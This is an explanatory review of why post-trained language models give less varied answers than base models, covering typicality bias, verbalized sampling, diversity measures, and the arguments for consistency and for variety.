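# Does restoring output diversity in language models cost helpfulness, reliability or safety?

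## How assistant training narrows a model's answers, and how variety is restored

Output diversity is how much a language model's answers vary when someone repeats the same request. Chat assistants have less of it than the raw models developers build them from. Since about 2022, researchers have documented this narrowing in summaries, stories, brainstorming and simulated opinion surveys, and they have since published a range of methods for restoring variety. They disagree about whether restoring it makes models less helpful, reliable or safe. Developers intend some of the narrowing, because training a model to be helpful, accurate and unwilling to assist with crimes involves making some outputs rare. A method that brings back rare outputs might bring back good ones, bad ones or both.

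A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A base model has been trained only to make these predictions, using a very large body of text. Post-training is everything developers then do to turn it into an assistant, or post-trained model. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, describe the three usual stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to follow instructions by training on example requests paired with answers. Preference training then uses judgements, by people or another AI, of which of two answers is better. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards the model for outputs that a program can check, such as the solution to an equation.

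Preference training has two common forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which answers raters prefer, then adjust the assistant to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the assistant on pairs of answers where raters preferred one to the other.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, illustrate the narrowing with a request for a joke about coffee. Asked five times, a post-trained model gives the same joke each time, that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. In their diagram, the base model spreads its probability over several jokes, including one about an espresso and one about a latte in therapy. A real base model needs extra prompting to answer at all, since it continues text rather than following instructions. The post-trained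 model almost never produces other jokes that are about as good as the mugging one. This concentration of answers on one or a few of the many acceptable ones is called mode collapse, after the statistical term for the most probable value.

Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities from which the software draws each token. At temperature T, the software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the likelier tokens, and one above 1 shifts it towards the less likely ones. The best-developed explanation of mode collapse also involves raising probabilities to a power.

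### Typicality bias

Earlier explanations mostly blamed the training algorithm, for instance for amplifying majority preferences. Zhang and colleagues identify a cause in the data, typicality bias, which is raters' tendency to prefer conventional text even when it is no more correct. The idea has some support in psychology, since people like what is familiar, judge easy-to-read text to be truer and better, and are less critical of what fits their expectations.

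The formal argument starts by writing the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real usefulness of the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the base model, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. The base model's probability is a proxy for typicality, because a base model assigns high probability to the kind of text that was common in its training data. If $\alpha$ is above zero, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

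RLHF then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving, which keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. This problem has a known exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Now substitute the first equation. The exponential of $(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ is simply $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the power $\alpha/\beta$, and the noise term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it disappears in the rescaling. What remains is

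$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0, the exponent $\gamma$ would be 1, and preference training would make bad answers less likely while keeping the base model's proportions among equally useful ones. Any positive $\alpha$ raises $\gamma$ above 1, and a weaker KL penalty (a smaller $\beta$) raises it further.

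A base model might give four equally funny coffee jokes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Because the jokes are equally useful, usefulness cancels out and only the exponent changes these probabilities.

| γ | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D | Chance that five requests all bring joke A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 4% |
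| 5 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 | under 0.01 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 76% |

An exponent of 5 would follow from, say, $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Joke A is no better than joke B, but it was somewhat more common to begin with, so the bias breaks the tie in its favor.

Zhang and colleagues found evidence that $\alpha$ is above zero in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the answer that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness score. Their regression estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised an answer's chance of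 getting the higher helpfulness score by 17 to 19 percentage points. On all 28,283 pairs, with correctness as a control variable, the estimates were a little lower, between 0.46 and 0.49.

They also tested five smaller base models on four other preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This evidence is weaker because most of those datasets have no separate correctness score, so the preferred answers may have been more probable simply because they were better. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, so the pattern also appears when a model does the rating.

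The sign of $\alpha$ looks solid to me-free scrutiny of the regression, but two things limit what follows from it.

The data are good evidence for the direction of the bias but weaker evidence for its size and meaning. Helpfulness depends on clarity as well as correctness, and a clear, well-ordered answer is also more probable under a base model than a muddled one, so some of the measured $\alpha$ may be a reasonable preference for clarity.

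The size of the effect is also a problem, because the reward equation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the regression used the average per token. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 per token gives an exponent of about 1.06 for answers of 100 tokens and about 1.4 for a joke of 15 tokens, not the 6.7 that comes from putting 0.57 straight into the formula. Whole answers can differ enormously in probability, so even an exponent slightly above 1 shifts the odds between them, but the HelpSteer figures do not by themselves imply a collapse as severe as the one in the bottom rows of the table.

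Collapse doesn't require a positive $\alpha$, either. If one joke is truly better by 0.2 units of reward and $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula multiplies its odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites theoretical work in which common rewards and KL penalties concentrate a model's answers on their own.

### Four ways to widen the answers

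Decoding settings change how the software draws tokens without changing the model. Temperature is the most familiar; others, such as top-p and min-p sampling, cut off the least probable tokens. Raising the temperature does not simply undo an exponent above 1, because the exponent applies to whole answers and temperature applies to single tokens. A high temperature therefore also makes wrong words more likely in the middle of a sentence. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Verine and colleagues that temperature cannot recover the variety lost in training.

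Some methods protect variety by changing the objectives of the training that reduces it. Skobelev and colleagues name three that do this for supervised fine-tuning, GEM, SED-SFT and TOFU, and other researchers have built variety into preference training. All of these methods require the model's weights and a new training run, so users of commercial assistants cannot apply them.

A third approach combines a post-trained model with its base model during text generation. In conformative decoding, which Peeperkorn and colleagues proposed in 2025, the base model's probabilities steer the assistant's choice of words. In other schemes, the base model writes a draft and the assistant revises it. These methods are the most directly relevant to safety because the base model has had no safety training.

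Prompting requires only a different request. A user can ask for another joke, ask for five jokes at once, or use verbalized sampling, in which the model gives several answers with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues publish a system prompt for verbalized sampling. It instructs the model to produce "a set of five possible responses" to each query, with every response in its own tag, containing a text and a numeric probability. The last instruction is either to sample at random from the full distribution or to sample from the tails, "such that the probability of each response is less than 0.10". The user's request, such as a short story about a bear, follows unchanged.

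The procedure runs like this:

1. The model writes k candidates with their probabilities in a single call. In the creative-writing tests k was 5.
2. If the user needs one answer, a program draws it from the candidates, either in proportion to the stated probabilities or with equal chances. If the user wants a collection, all the candidates stay.
3. To reach N answers, the program repeats the call N/k times. The creative-writing tests used 30 answers per prompt, hence six calls.

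The model writes the stated probabilities as part of its answer. They are not its internal probabilities, and they need not add up to one. In the coffee example, the five jokes have stated probabilities of 0.12, 0.07, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.06, which total 0.47, so they have to be rescaled before a weighted draw. Setting a lower maximum probability in the prompt generally produces more varied answers. In one variant, the model reasons before it gives the candidates. In another, it gives them over several turns of a conversation.

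Zhang and colleagues argue that this should work on a collapsed model because the model still gives the most typical response to any request, but which response is most typical depends on the form of the request. If asked for a joke, the model gives the most typical joke. If asked for five jokes, it gives a list of different jokes, with no indication of how common each should be. If asked for jokes with probabilities, it can describe the whole distribution of jokes. Their proof shows only that a list with probabilities could reproduce the base model's distribution if the model reports the probabilities accurately, and whether it does has to be tested.

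In their test, the model had to name a US state. Direct prompting gave California 95% of the time, Texas 4.8% and Ohio 0.2%. With verbalized sampling, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the frequency of state names in RedPajama, a public training corpus (a KL divergence of 0.12). RedPajama is only a proxy for Claude's training data, and states are an easy case with fifty known answers. Still, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also reports that models can describe distributions they fail to sample from, and attributes the failure to post-training for instruction-following. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) uses only the descriptions, having models state probabilities over 300 US airports as travel destinations.

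### Measuring variety

The oldest measures count shared words. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Such measures count a paraphrase as a new idea, so they can greatly overstate diversity. Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3, an open family of models, through its training stages. On story prompts, training raised the reasoning version's word-based diversity score from 0.23 to 0.80 but lowered its meaning-based score from 0.54 to 0.20.

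The meaning-based score uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. Zhang and colleagues compute the average similarity between all pairs of answers and subtract it from one, so that 0% means identical and 100% means maximally different. Paraphrases therefore count as similar, but so can opposing answers such as "yes, because of the cost" and "no, because of the cost", since they are about the same thing. To detect such disagreement, Karouzos and colleagues added a classifier that identifies contradictions between answers. On questions about contested values, the embedding score of the Olmo reasoning model had dropped by 78%, yet its answers contradicted one another more often than they agreed. They could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or incoherence. Embedding scores also depend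 on the embedding model, so figures from different papers are rarely comparable.

A third approach measures functional diversity, the number of answers that differ in ways a user would care about. Fortier and colleagues asked for metaphors and recorded only the image, so two sentences comparing time to a river count as one idea. Skobelev and colleagues take the reciprocal of the chance that two independent answers coincide, which gives an effective number of choices. In the table of jokes above, the base model has 3.3 effective jokes, and at an exponent of 5 it has 1.5. The weakness of this approach is that someone must first decide what counts as the same answer, which is simple for a US state or a survey option but much harder for a poem.

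None of these measures distinguishes a good unusual answer from a wrong one. They also don't establish how much variety is right, so Skobelev and colleagues compare models with people. Before further training, three of their four small models repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as survey respondents did. On programming problems, however, at least one of the four models wrote more varied programs than people did, and at least one wrote less varied ones.

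### How much training removes, and how much a prompt brings back

The developers of the Tulu 3 model family released a copy after every training stage, so researchers can measure how much variety is lost at each one. Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter version continue poems and measured the diversity of the results by embedding distance. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30% across the stages.

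These figures only partly fit the typicality account. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by 24.6 points before the model had seen any preference data, and DPO lowered it by another 10, though each stage cut the score roughly in half. The base model's score also overstates its useful variety, because a model that does not reliably follow instructions will drift off task, and the score counts that drift as variety.

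Fortier and colleagues left base models out of their stage-by-stage comparison because of that difficulty with prompting. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 models. The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, with most requests scoring above 0.7 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, and the later stages increased similarity only modestly. This may conflict with the poem figures less than it seems to, because halving diversity from 20.8% to 10.8% is the same change as raising similarity from about 0.79 to 0.89, which looks modest.

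The averages across the models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a rough estimate of how much of the recovery comes from the probabilities and how much comes from asking for several answers at once.

| Task | Direct request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

A plain list brings about 60% of the gain for stories, two-thirds for poems and nearly 90% for jokes. Human raters found a similar pattern. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they scored pairs of jokes 1.83 with direct requests, 2.93 with a list and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. The probabilities mattered more for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 respectively.

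The early loss in the Tulu figures may mean that some of the narrowness was already in the base model. Fortier and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors that taught only the format, with none on the five test topics. The model still favoured one image for four of the five topics. They then added one odd metaphor per topic to the training data, such as time as a sandwich, using the same prompt as in the later test. The model did not pick it up, and 48 of its 100 metaphors about time still used a river. It began to repeat an odd example only after training on five to seven copies. In their reading, fine-tuning reveals and strengthens preferences that the base model already has. The typicality account also holds that answers move toward the base model's favourites, but it implies a different remedy. If teaching a format is enough to bring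 the favourites out, preference data free of typicality bias would still leave much of the narrowing in place.

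## The case for consistent, conventional answers

Even if cleaner preference data could undo the narrowing, many people who deploy language models would not want to undo all of it. A company whose chatbot explains refund rules wants it to give every customer the same account of them, and a hospital wants a model to give the standard dose. Some arguments for uniform answers concern how people rely on a model and check it, and others concern whether the missing answers were worth having.

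### Predictability

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a conceptual framework with no measurements, describes safety as a kind of convergence. It places model behaviour on a scale from homogeneous (the same answer every time) to heterogeneous (varied answers) and argues that the goal of the task decides which is better. When the goal is safety, the paper treats variation as a defect, because a safe model keeps to its rules however someone phrases the request.

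Dhingra's account has two parts, refusal and compliance. Refusal keeps a model from producing prohibited content, such as weapons instructions, malware or private data. It has to work even when someone rewords the request, translates it or presents it as role-play. Safe completion is a softer form of refusal in which the model helps with the user's underlying purpose but leaves out the dangerous details. Compliance means following an outside standard. In medicine, law and finance, a single wrong answer can cause financial loss or death, so safety there means keeping to established professional and legal standards. Businesses usually also want reproducible answers that fit their brand, and Dhingra counts it as a compliance failure when a commercial chatbot gives inconsistent answers to the same question. Several legal frameworks also require companies to be able to trace and audit what a system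 did in high-stakes uses.

OpenAI has made a similar case for its own models, whose intended behavior it describes in a public document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which apply when nobody has stated a preference. Defaults are meant to let people anticipate what a model will do without writing instructions for every case. Defaults on tone and style can shift with the context, but those on truthfulness and objectivity change only if someone explicitly asks, so that a model's account of the facts does not depend on what the user seems to want to hear. OpenAI also argues that specific guidance "reduces variation across similar prompts".

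OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* compares the two versions and finds the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. One of the new examples shows the kind of predictability OpenAI wants. A user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on deference to government agencies. In the good answer, the model explains the decision and gives the views of supporters and critics, while in the bad one it slants the account to suit a Democrat without saying so.

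In the same rewrite, OpenAI deleted most of its detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it did so because it believes the form of an answer should suit each user's preferences, language and culture. So OpenAI wants two users to get the same facts and the same even-handedness, in whatever words suit them. A model with varied output could meet that demand, which is much weaker than requiring identical text. The rewrite may even make models less predictable. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a case, and judgment is usually harder to predict than the result of a detailed rule.

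Customers rarely use identical wording, which weakens the argument from predictability. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt produces the same answer (apart from small numerical differences between runs). Suppose that a model, asked whether a warranty covers water damage, would say yes with a probability of 51% and no with a probability of 49%. At temperature zero, every customer who uses that wording is told yes. If a slight rewording lowers the probability of yes to 49%, the answer changes to no for everyone who uses it, and a company that tested only the first wording would miss the inconsistency. With ordinary sampling, the same rewording would barely change the mix of answers.

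Dhingra's standard for safety is stricter than the determinism businesses ask for, since it requires the same behaviour across paraphrases, which no temperature setting can ensure. Auditors need a record of what the model told a customer, and a log provides one even when the model sampled its answer at random, so they don't strictly need determinism. Still, random sampling adds inconsistency of its own, and it shouldn't cause two customers with the same refund question to get conflicting rules.

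### Testing

A tester has to check a deterministic answer only once, as long as the question, the model and the settings stay the same. If answers are drawn at random, the tester has to estimate how often they fail, and measuring a low failure rate takes many samples.

If each answer fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ answers is

$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}$$

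When $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and $n$ is 10,000, this comes to 63%, so someone who samples 10,000 answers to a single question still has a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

A tester who sees no failures in $n$ answers can still set an upper limit on the failure rate $p$. The usual limit is the value of $p$ at which a test with no failures would happen only 5% of the time, found by solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 answers to the same question, with no failures.

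| Answers tested, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance that the test misses a 1-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

The row for four answers matches a test OpenAI used to evaluate o3-pro in June 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the "4/4 reliability" test credits a model with a question only if it answers correctly in all four attempts. This is stricter than testing one attempt, because a model that is right 90% of the time passes only 66% of the time. The pass rate over a large set of questions is a useful measure of average reliability, but four correct answers to a single question are weak evidence that the model answers that question reliably.

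Small failure rates matter because popular services give so many answers. A rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 100 failures per million answers. Testers must also read more answers when a method widens a model's output. For example, when verbalized sampling draws only from the tails of the distribution, no single answer represents what most users will see.

The same arithmetic, however, applies to wordings. Repeating a phrasing to a deterministic model teaches the tester nothing new, but showing that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the ways customers phrase their questions still takes about 30,000 different phrasings with no failures, because what customers type still varies randomly. When a deterministic model fails, it also fails for everyone who uses that phrasing, which advocates of variety count against uniform models.

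Random sampling can help testers find rare failures. If a model would recommend a dangerous dose 5% of the time, the tested prompt may never produce that dose at temperature zero, though a slightly reworded prompt might. A hundred random samples would have a 99.4% chance of producing it at least once. A developer can therefore sample widely during testing and use narrow settings in the product.

Checks also stop being valid when the provider changes the model. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, and automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. Five days later it changed the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant. In June 2025 it rolled back a version of o4-mini that was less than a week old, because its monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. Businesses that use OpenAI's API have had somewhat more stability, since several retirements applied only to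 ChatGPT.

The testing argument is strongest when the inputs are fixed. If a bank's customers choose among 200 buttons, 200 checks cover everything until the model changes, but the bank could then store the 200 approved answers instead of running a language model. Once customers can type freely, determinism still saves the tester from repeating each prompt, but it can't guarantee that the system will behave as it did in the test. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit to training, which it says can never cover every context that comes up in real use. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company's current models do not yet fully follow the October version of the Model Spec.

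### Convention as evidence

Standard advice is often standard because people have tried it. Doctors have given the usual dose of a drug to many patients, so they know roughly what goes wrong and how often. Courts have already interpreted the usual wording of a contract clause. A new clause might be better drafted, but nobody knows how a judge will read it. In such cases, the fact that an answer is conventional gives readers information they could not get from the answer itself.

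Dhingra's idea of compliance depends on this kind of accumulated experience, and the new Model Spec also allows for it. One of the Spec's five values is care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes care as including "following relevant social and professional norms" and doing work that people can rely on.

However, Zhang and colleagues measured typicality bias by comparing answers that raters had scored as equally correct. If raters preferred the more typical of two such answers, they were rewarding something other than correctness.

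This reply is good but incomplete, because a correctness score is only a rater's judgement. Suppose conventional answers to some medical question are right 90% of the time and unusual ones 60% of the time, and raters recognise whether an answer is right 80% of the time. Among the answers they mark as correct, 97% of the conventional ones are correct, but only 86% of the unusual ones. The conventional answers are still the safer choice, even though both groups have the same score. These numbers are invented, but in general, matching answers on an imperfect score removes only part of the real difference between them. Some of the measured bias could therefore be a sensible response to information that the scores don't include, though the scores alone can't show how much.

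This defence does not extend very far. The most common coffee joke has no track record that makes it safer than other coffee jokes. Yet in the reward equation that Zhang and colleagues use, the typicality bonus $\alpha$ has the same value for every prompt. If real reward models behave like the equation, the training that favours the standard dose also favours the most common joke.

The frequency of a claim in text is also a poor substitute for testing it. Popular myths are common, and in text written over decades, advice that doctors have abandoned can appear more often than the advice that replaced it. A hospital that wants its assistant to follow standard care would probably do better to put the current guideline in the prompt than to rely on the model's general preference for familiar text.

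### Several answers in one

Most diversity scores compare whole answers, so they can miss variety within a single answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that this makes post-training look more destructive than it is. They use two terms from Sorensen and colleagues. A model has distributional pluralism if it gives different views when asked the same question repeatedly, and Overton pluralism if it presents several reasonable views in one answer. They claim that post-training replaces distributional pluralism with Overton pluralism and discards mainly unhelpful material.

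They tested this on 434 short questions about controversial topics from the ConflictingQA dataset, and on 50 open-ended questions they call LIMA-OE, mostly from online forums. They mainly compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its post-trained version, Llama 2 Chat. They also ran the base model with a prompt containing instructions and a few worked examples, which makes it act more like an assistant without further training. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4 rated the answers, and the researchers measured similarity as the share of word stems two answers had in common.

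| Questions | Model | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Word overlap between answers | Length relative to base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictingQA | Base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 1 |
| ConflictingQA | Base with examples | 4.00 | 0.23 | 5.5 |
| ConflictingQA | Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 11.1 |
| LIMA-OE | Base | 3.08 | 0.11 | 1 |
| LIMA-OE | Base with examples | 4.34 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| LIMA-OE | Chat | 4.94 | 0.34 | 3.7 |

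The chat model's answers were more alike, but they were also longer, and GPT-4 rated them far more helpful. To check whether post-training had removed useful content, Lake and colleagues compared each chat answer with five base-model answers to the same question. GPT-4 judged how much of each base answer the chat answer covered and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. If useful content had been lost, many helpful base answers should have contained material missing from the chat answer. On LIMA-OE, the base answers with such material tended to be the unhelpful ones.

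They then sorted the answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly took one side, but which side varied from sample to sample. The chat model answered "both" much more often and was more consistent. The good answer in OpenAI's Supreme Court example also includes the views of both supporters and critics.

Lake and colleagues also tested whether the base model could already write answers like the chat model's. They gave it worked examples from the chat model and a summary of the desired answer. On LIMA-OE, the closest of five attempts had a word overlap of 0.33 with the chat model's answer, about the same as the average overlap among the chat model's own answers (0.34). On ConflictingQA, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. They conclude that post-training selects the useful part of what a base model can already write. However, the test favored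 the base model, because it received a summary of the answer and its best attempt was compared with an average.

The coverage result matters most to this argument, but it has several weaknesses. Answer length explains part of it. On ConflictingQA, one chat answer contains more than twice as much text as five base-model answers combined, so we would expect it to cover more.

The study also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which made rare views hard to find because it squares the token probabilities before rescaling them. If one early token decides which view an answer takes, a view with a 10% chance at a temperature of 1 falls to about 1.2%, and the chance that five samples include it falls from 41% to about 6%. The study therefore shows that post-training kept most of what the base model commonly said, but it is much weaker evidence about uncommon views.

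Another problem is that GPT-4 judged which answers were helpful. Its ratings in the UltraFeedback data suggest that it might share the human preference for conventional text. If it does, it could mark a good but unusual answer as unhelpful, and the study would record no loss.

Lake and colleagues list other limits. They used two English datasets and models of no more than 7 billion parameters, and they could not detect viewpoints that the base model lacked. They also warn against taking the results as evidence that models handle diverse viewpoints well in high-stakes settings. Newer models may behave differently. Karouzos and colleagues got contradictory answers from the Olmo 3 reasoning model, which suggests that it does not consistently present both sides.

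Even if the finding holds for current models, it applies only to questions whose answers can be combined. LIMA-OE leaves out tasks such as rewriting documents, and neither dataset tests fiction. A model can list four treatments for back pain in one reply, but if it merges four short stories, the reader gets only one story. Combining answers also provides less variety across a population than for an individual. If a thousand people ask who the greatest woman in history was and all receive the same five names, each person sees some variety, but the whole group still sees only five names.

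## The case for variety

Advocates of variety worry mainly about a model's effect on a whole population of readers. Someone who always recommends the same book influences a few friends, but a popular model gives its most common answer to millions of people, so even a slight tilt toward one answer can change what a society reads and writes. Advocates argue that training erases minority views, that models understate how much people differ, that people who write with models produce more similar work, and that many systems now make the same mistakes. Some also call uniformity a safety problem in itself.

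### From a majority to near-unanimity

Typicality bias favours one of two equally correct answers. When raters disagree about which answer is better, preference training also exaggerates the majority's preference, even if no rater has a typicality bias. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves this from the standard assumptions behind RLHF and DPO.

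Suppose that a share $p$ of raters prefers answer A to answer B. The usual reward model, called the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers A:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The reward model fits the votes best when this probability equals the actual share, so the gap $r_A - r_B$ becomes $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the raters' odds. RLHF's exact solution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model (the model before preference training) by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Dividing the result for A by the result for B gives

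$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the reference model is equally likely to give either, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model's odds of giving A are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so it gives A 98% of the time. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

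| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | Model gives A, β = 0.1 | Model gives A, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

A reference model that prefers B offers little protection. Even if it favours B by nine to one, the trained model gives A about 86% of the time in the 60–40 case.

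Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With a reference model that rates the options equally likely and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the multi-option version of their formula gives the minimum wage a probability of over 99.99%. Nearly half of the people surveyed would almost never see the answer they favour. Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, sets the reward for variety separately from the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so that a developer can aim to match the proportions of raters who favour each answer.

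The proof describes an ideal case in which the reward model fits the votes perfectly and training continues until no further improvement is possible. Real training stops earlier, so the 98% is the result that training moves toward, not a measurement of any model.

A more basic difficulty is that a split vote does not show why raters disagreed. If all the raters think A is better but carelessly pick the other answer 40% of the time, the votes still split 60–40, and a model that gives A 98% of the time has usefully corrected their errors. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset the team used for training, and the team cites work that attributes much of this disagreement to random error. The argument is therefore strongest for questions of value, where a 40% minority probably does hold a different view.

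Raters often disagree about open-ended requests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of answers, and the votes tended to be widely split. They also found that reward model scores correlated less well with human ratings among answers that people rated about equally. They conclude that reward models give different scores to answers of similar merit, which would lead training to favour one of them for no good reason. Some of the drop in correlation is automatic, though, because answers with similar human ratings leave little variation for any reward model to predict.

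### Simulated people

Researchers who use models in place of people in surveys and experiments are particularly interested in variety. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested whether ten open models could reproduce the differences between people. The models, each with 7 billion parameters, formed five pairs. In most pairs, one model had learned from example answers and the other had also learned from preference ratings, usually made by an AI.

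The first task was to match words with colours. In an earlier study, people had seen words such as "chalk" and "obligation" and picked the closest of 88 colours, twice for each word. Murthy and colleagues asked the models for colour codes for the same 199 words, also twice, with 150 simulated participants per model. Collecting two answers lets the researchers separate uncertainty from real disagreement. If everyone is equally unsure what colour an obligation is, one person's two answers will differ about as much as answers from two different people. If each person has a settled association, their own two answers will be closer together than answers from different people. The diversity score measures how much more answers differ between people than within one person's pair. People scored 15.82, and no model came near it.

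In the second task, participants judged which of two things was more like a third, for example whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. The items were ten animals and ten US politicians. From these judgements, a clustering algorithm estimated the probability that a population had more than one concept of each item. Among people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Only a few models without preference training reached the human level, and the models' concepts of politicians generally varied no more than their concepts of animals.

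Murthy and colleagues tried several ways to simulate many people with one model. They raised the temperature to 1.5 and 2, and they began the prompt with a persona (race, gender, home town, age and occupation), an unrelated passage, or a passage of scrambled words. The unrelated and scrambled text increased diversity more than the personas did, though the scrambled words probably gave the models no information about real differences between people.

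The colour score may explain part of this result, because randomness alone raises it. If identical participants answered red or blue by tossing a coin, about half would repeat their first answer and half would not. Most individual gaps would then differ from the population average, so the score would be above zero even though nobody had a settled opinion.

Preference training lowered diversity overall in both tasks, though the Gemma pair was an exception in some settings. The effect looks small beside the gap between models and people. In the colour task, the regression estimate was about −0.5, which is only 3% of the human score if the two are on the same scale. In that case, most of the gap must have another cause, which fits the evidence from Tulu that much of the narrowing happens before preference training. The study can't show how base models would have done, because the only one in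 the set, Llama 2, gave so many unusable answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of both analyses.

### Similar stories, similar models

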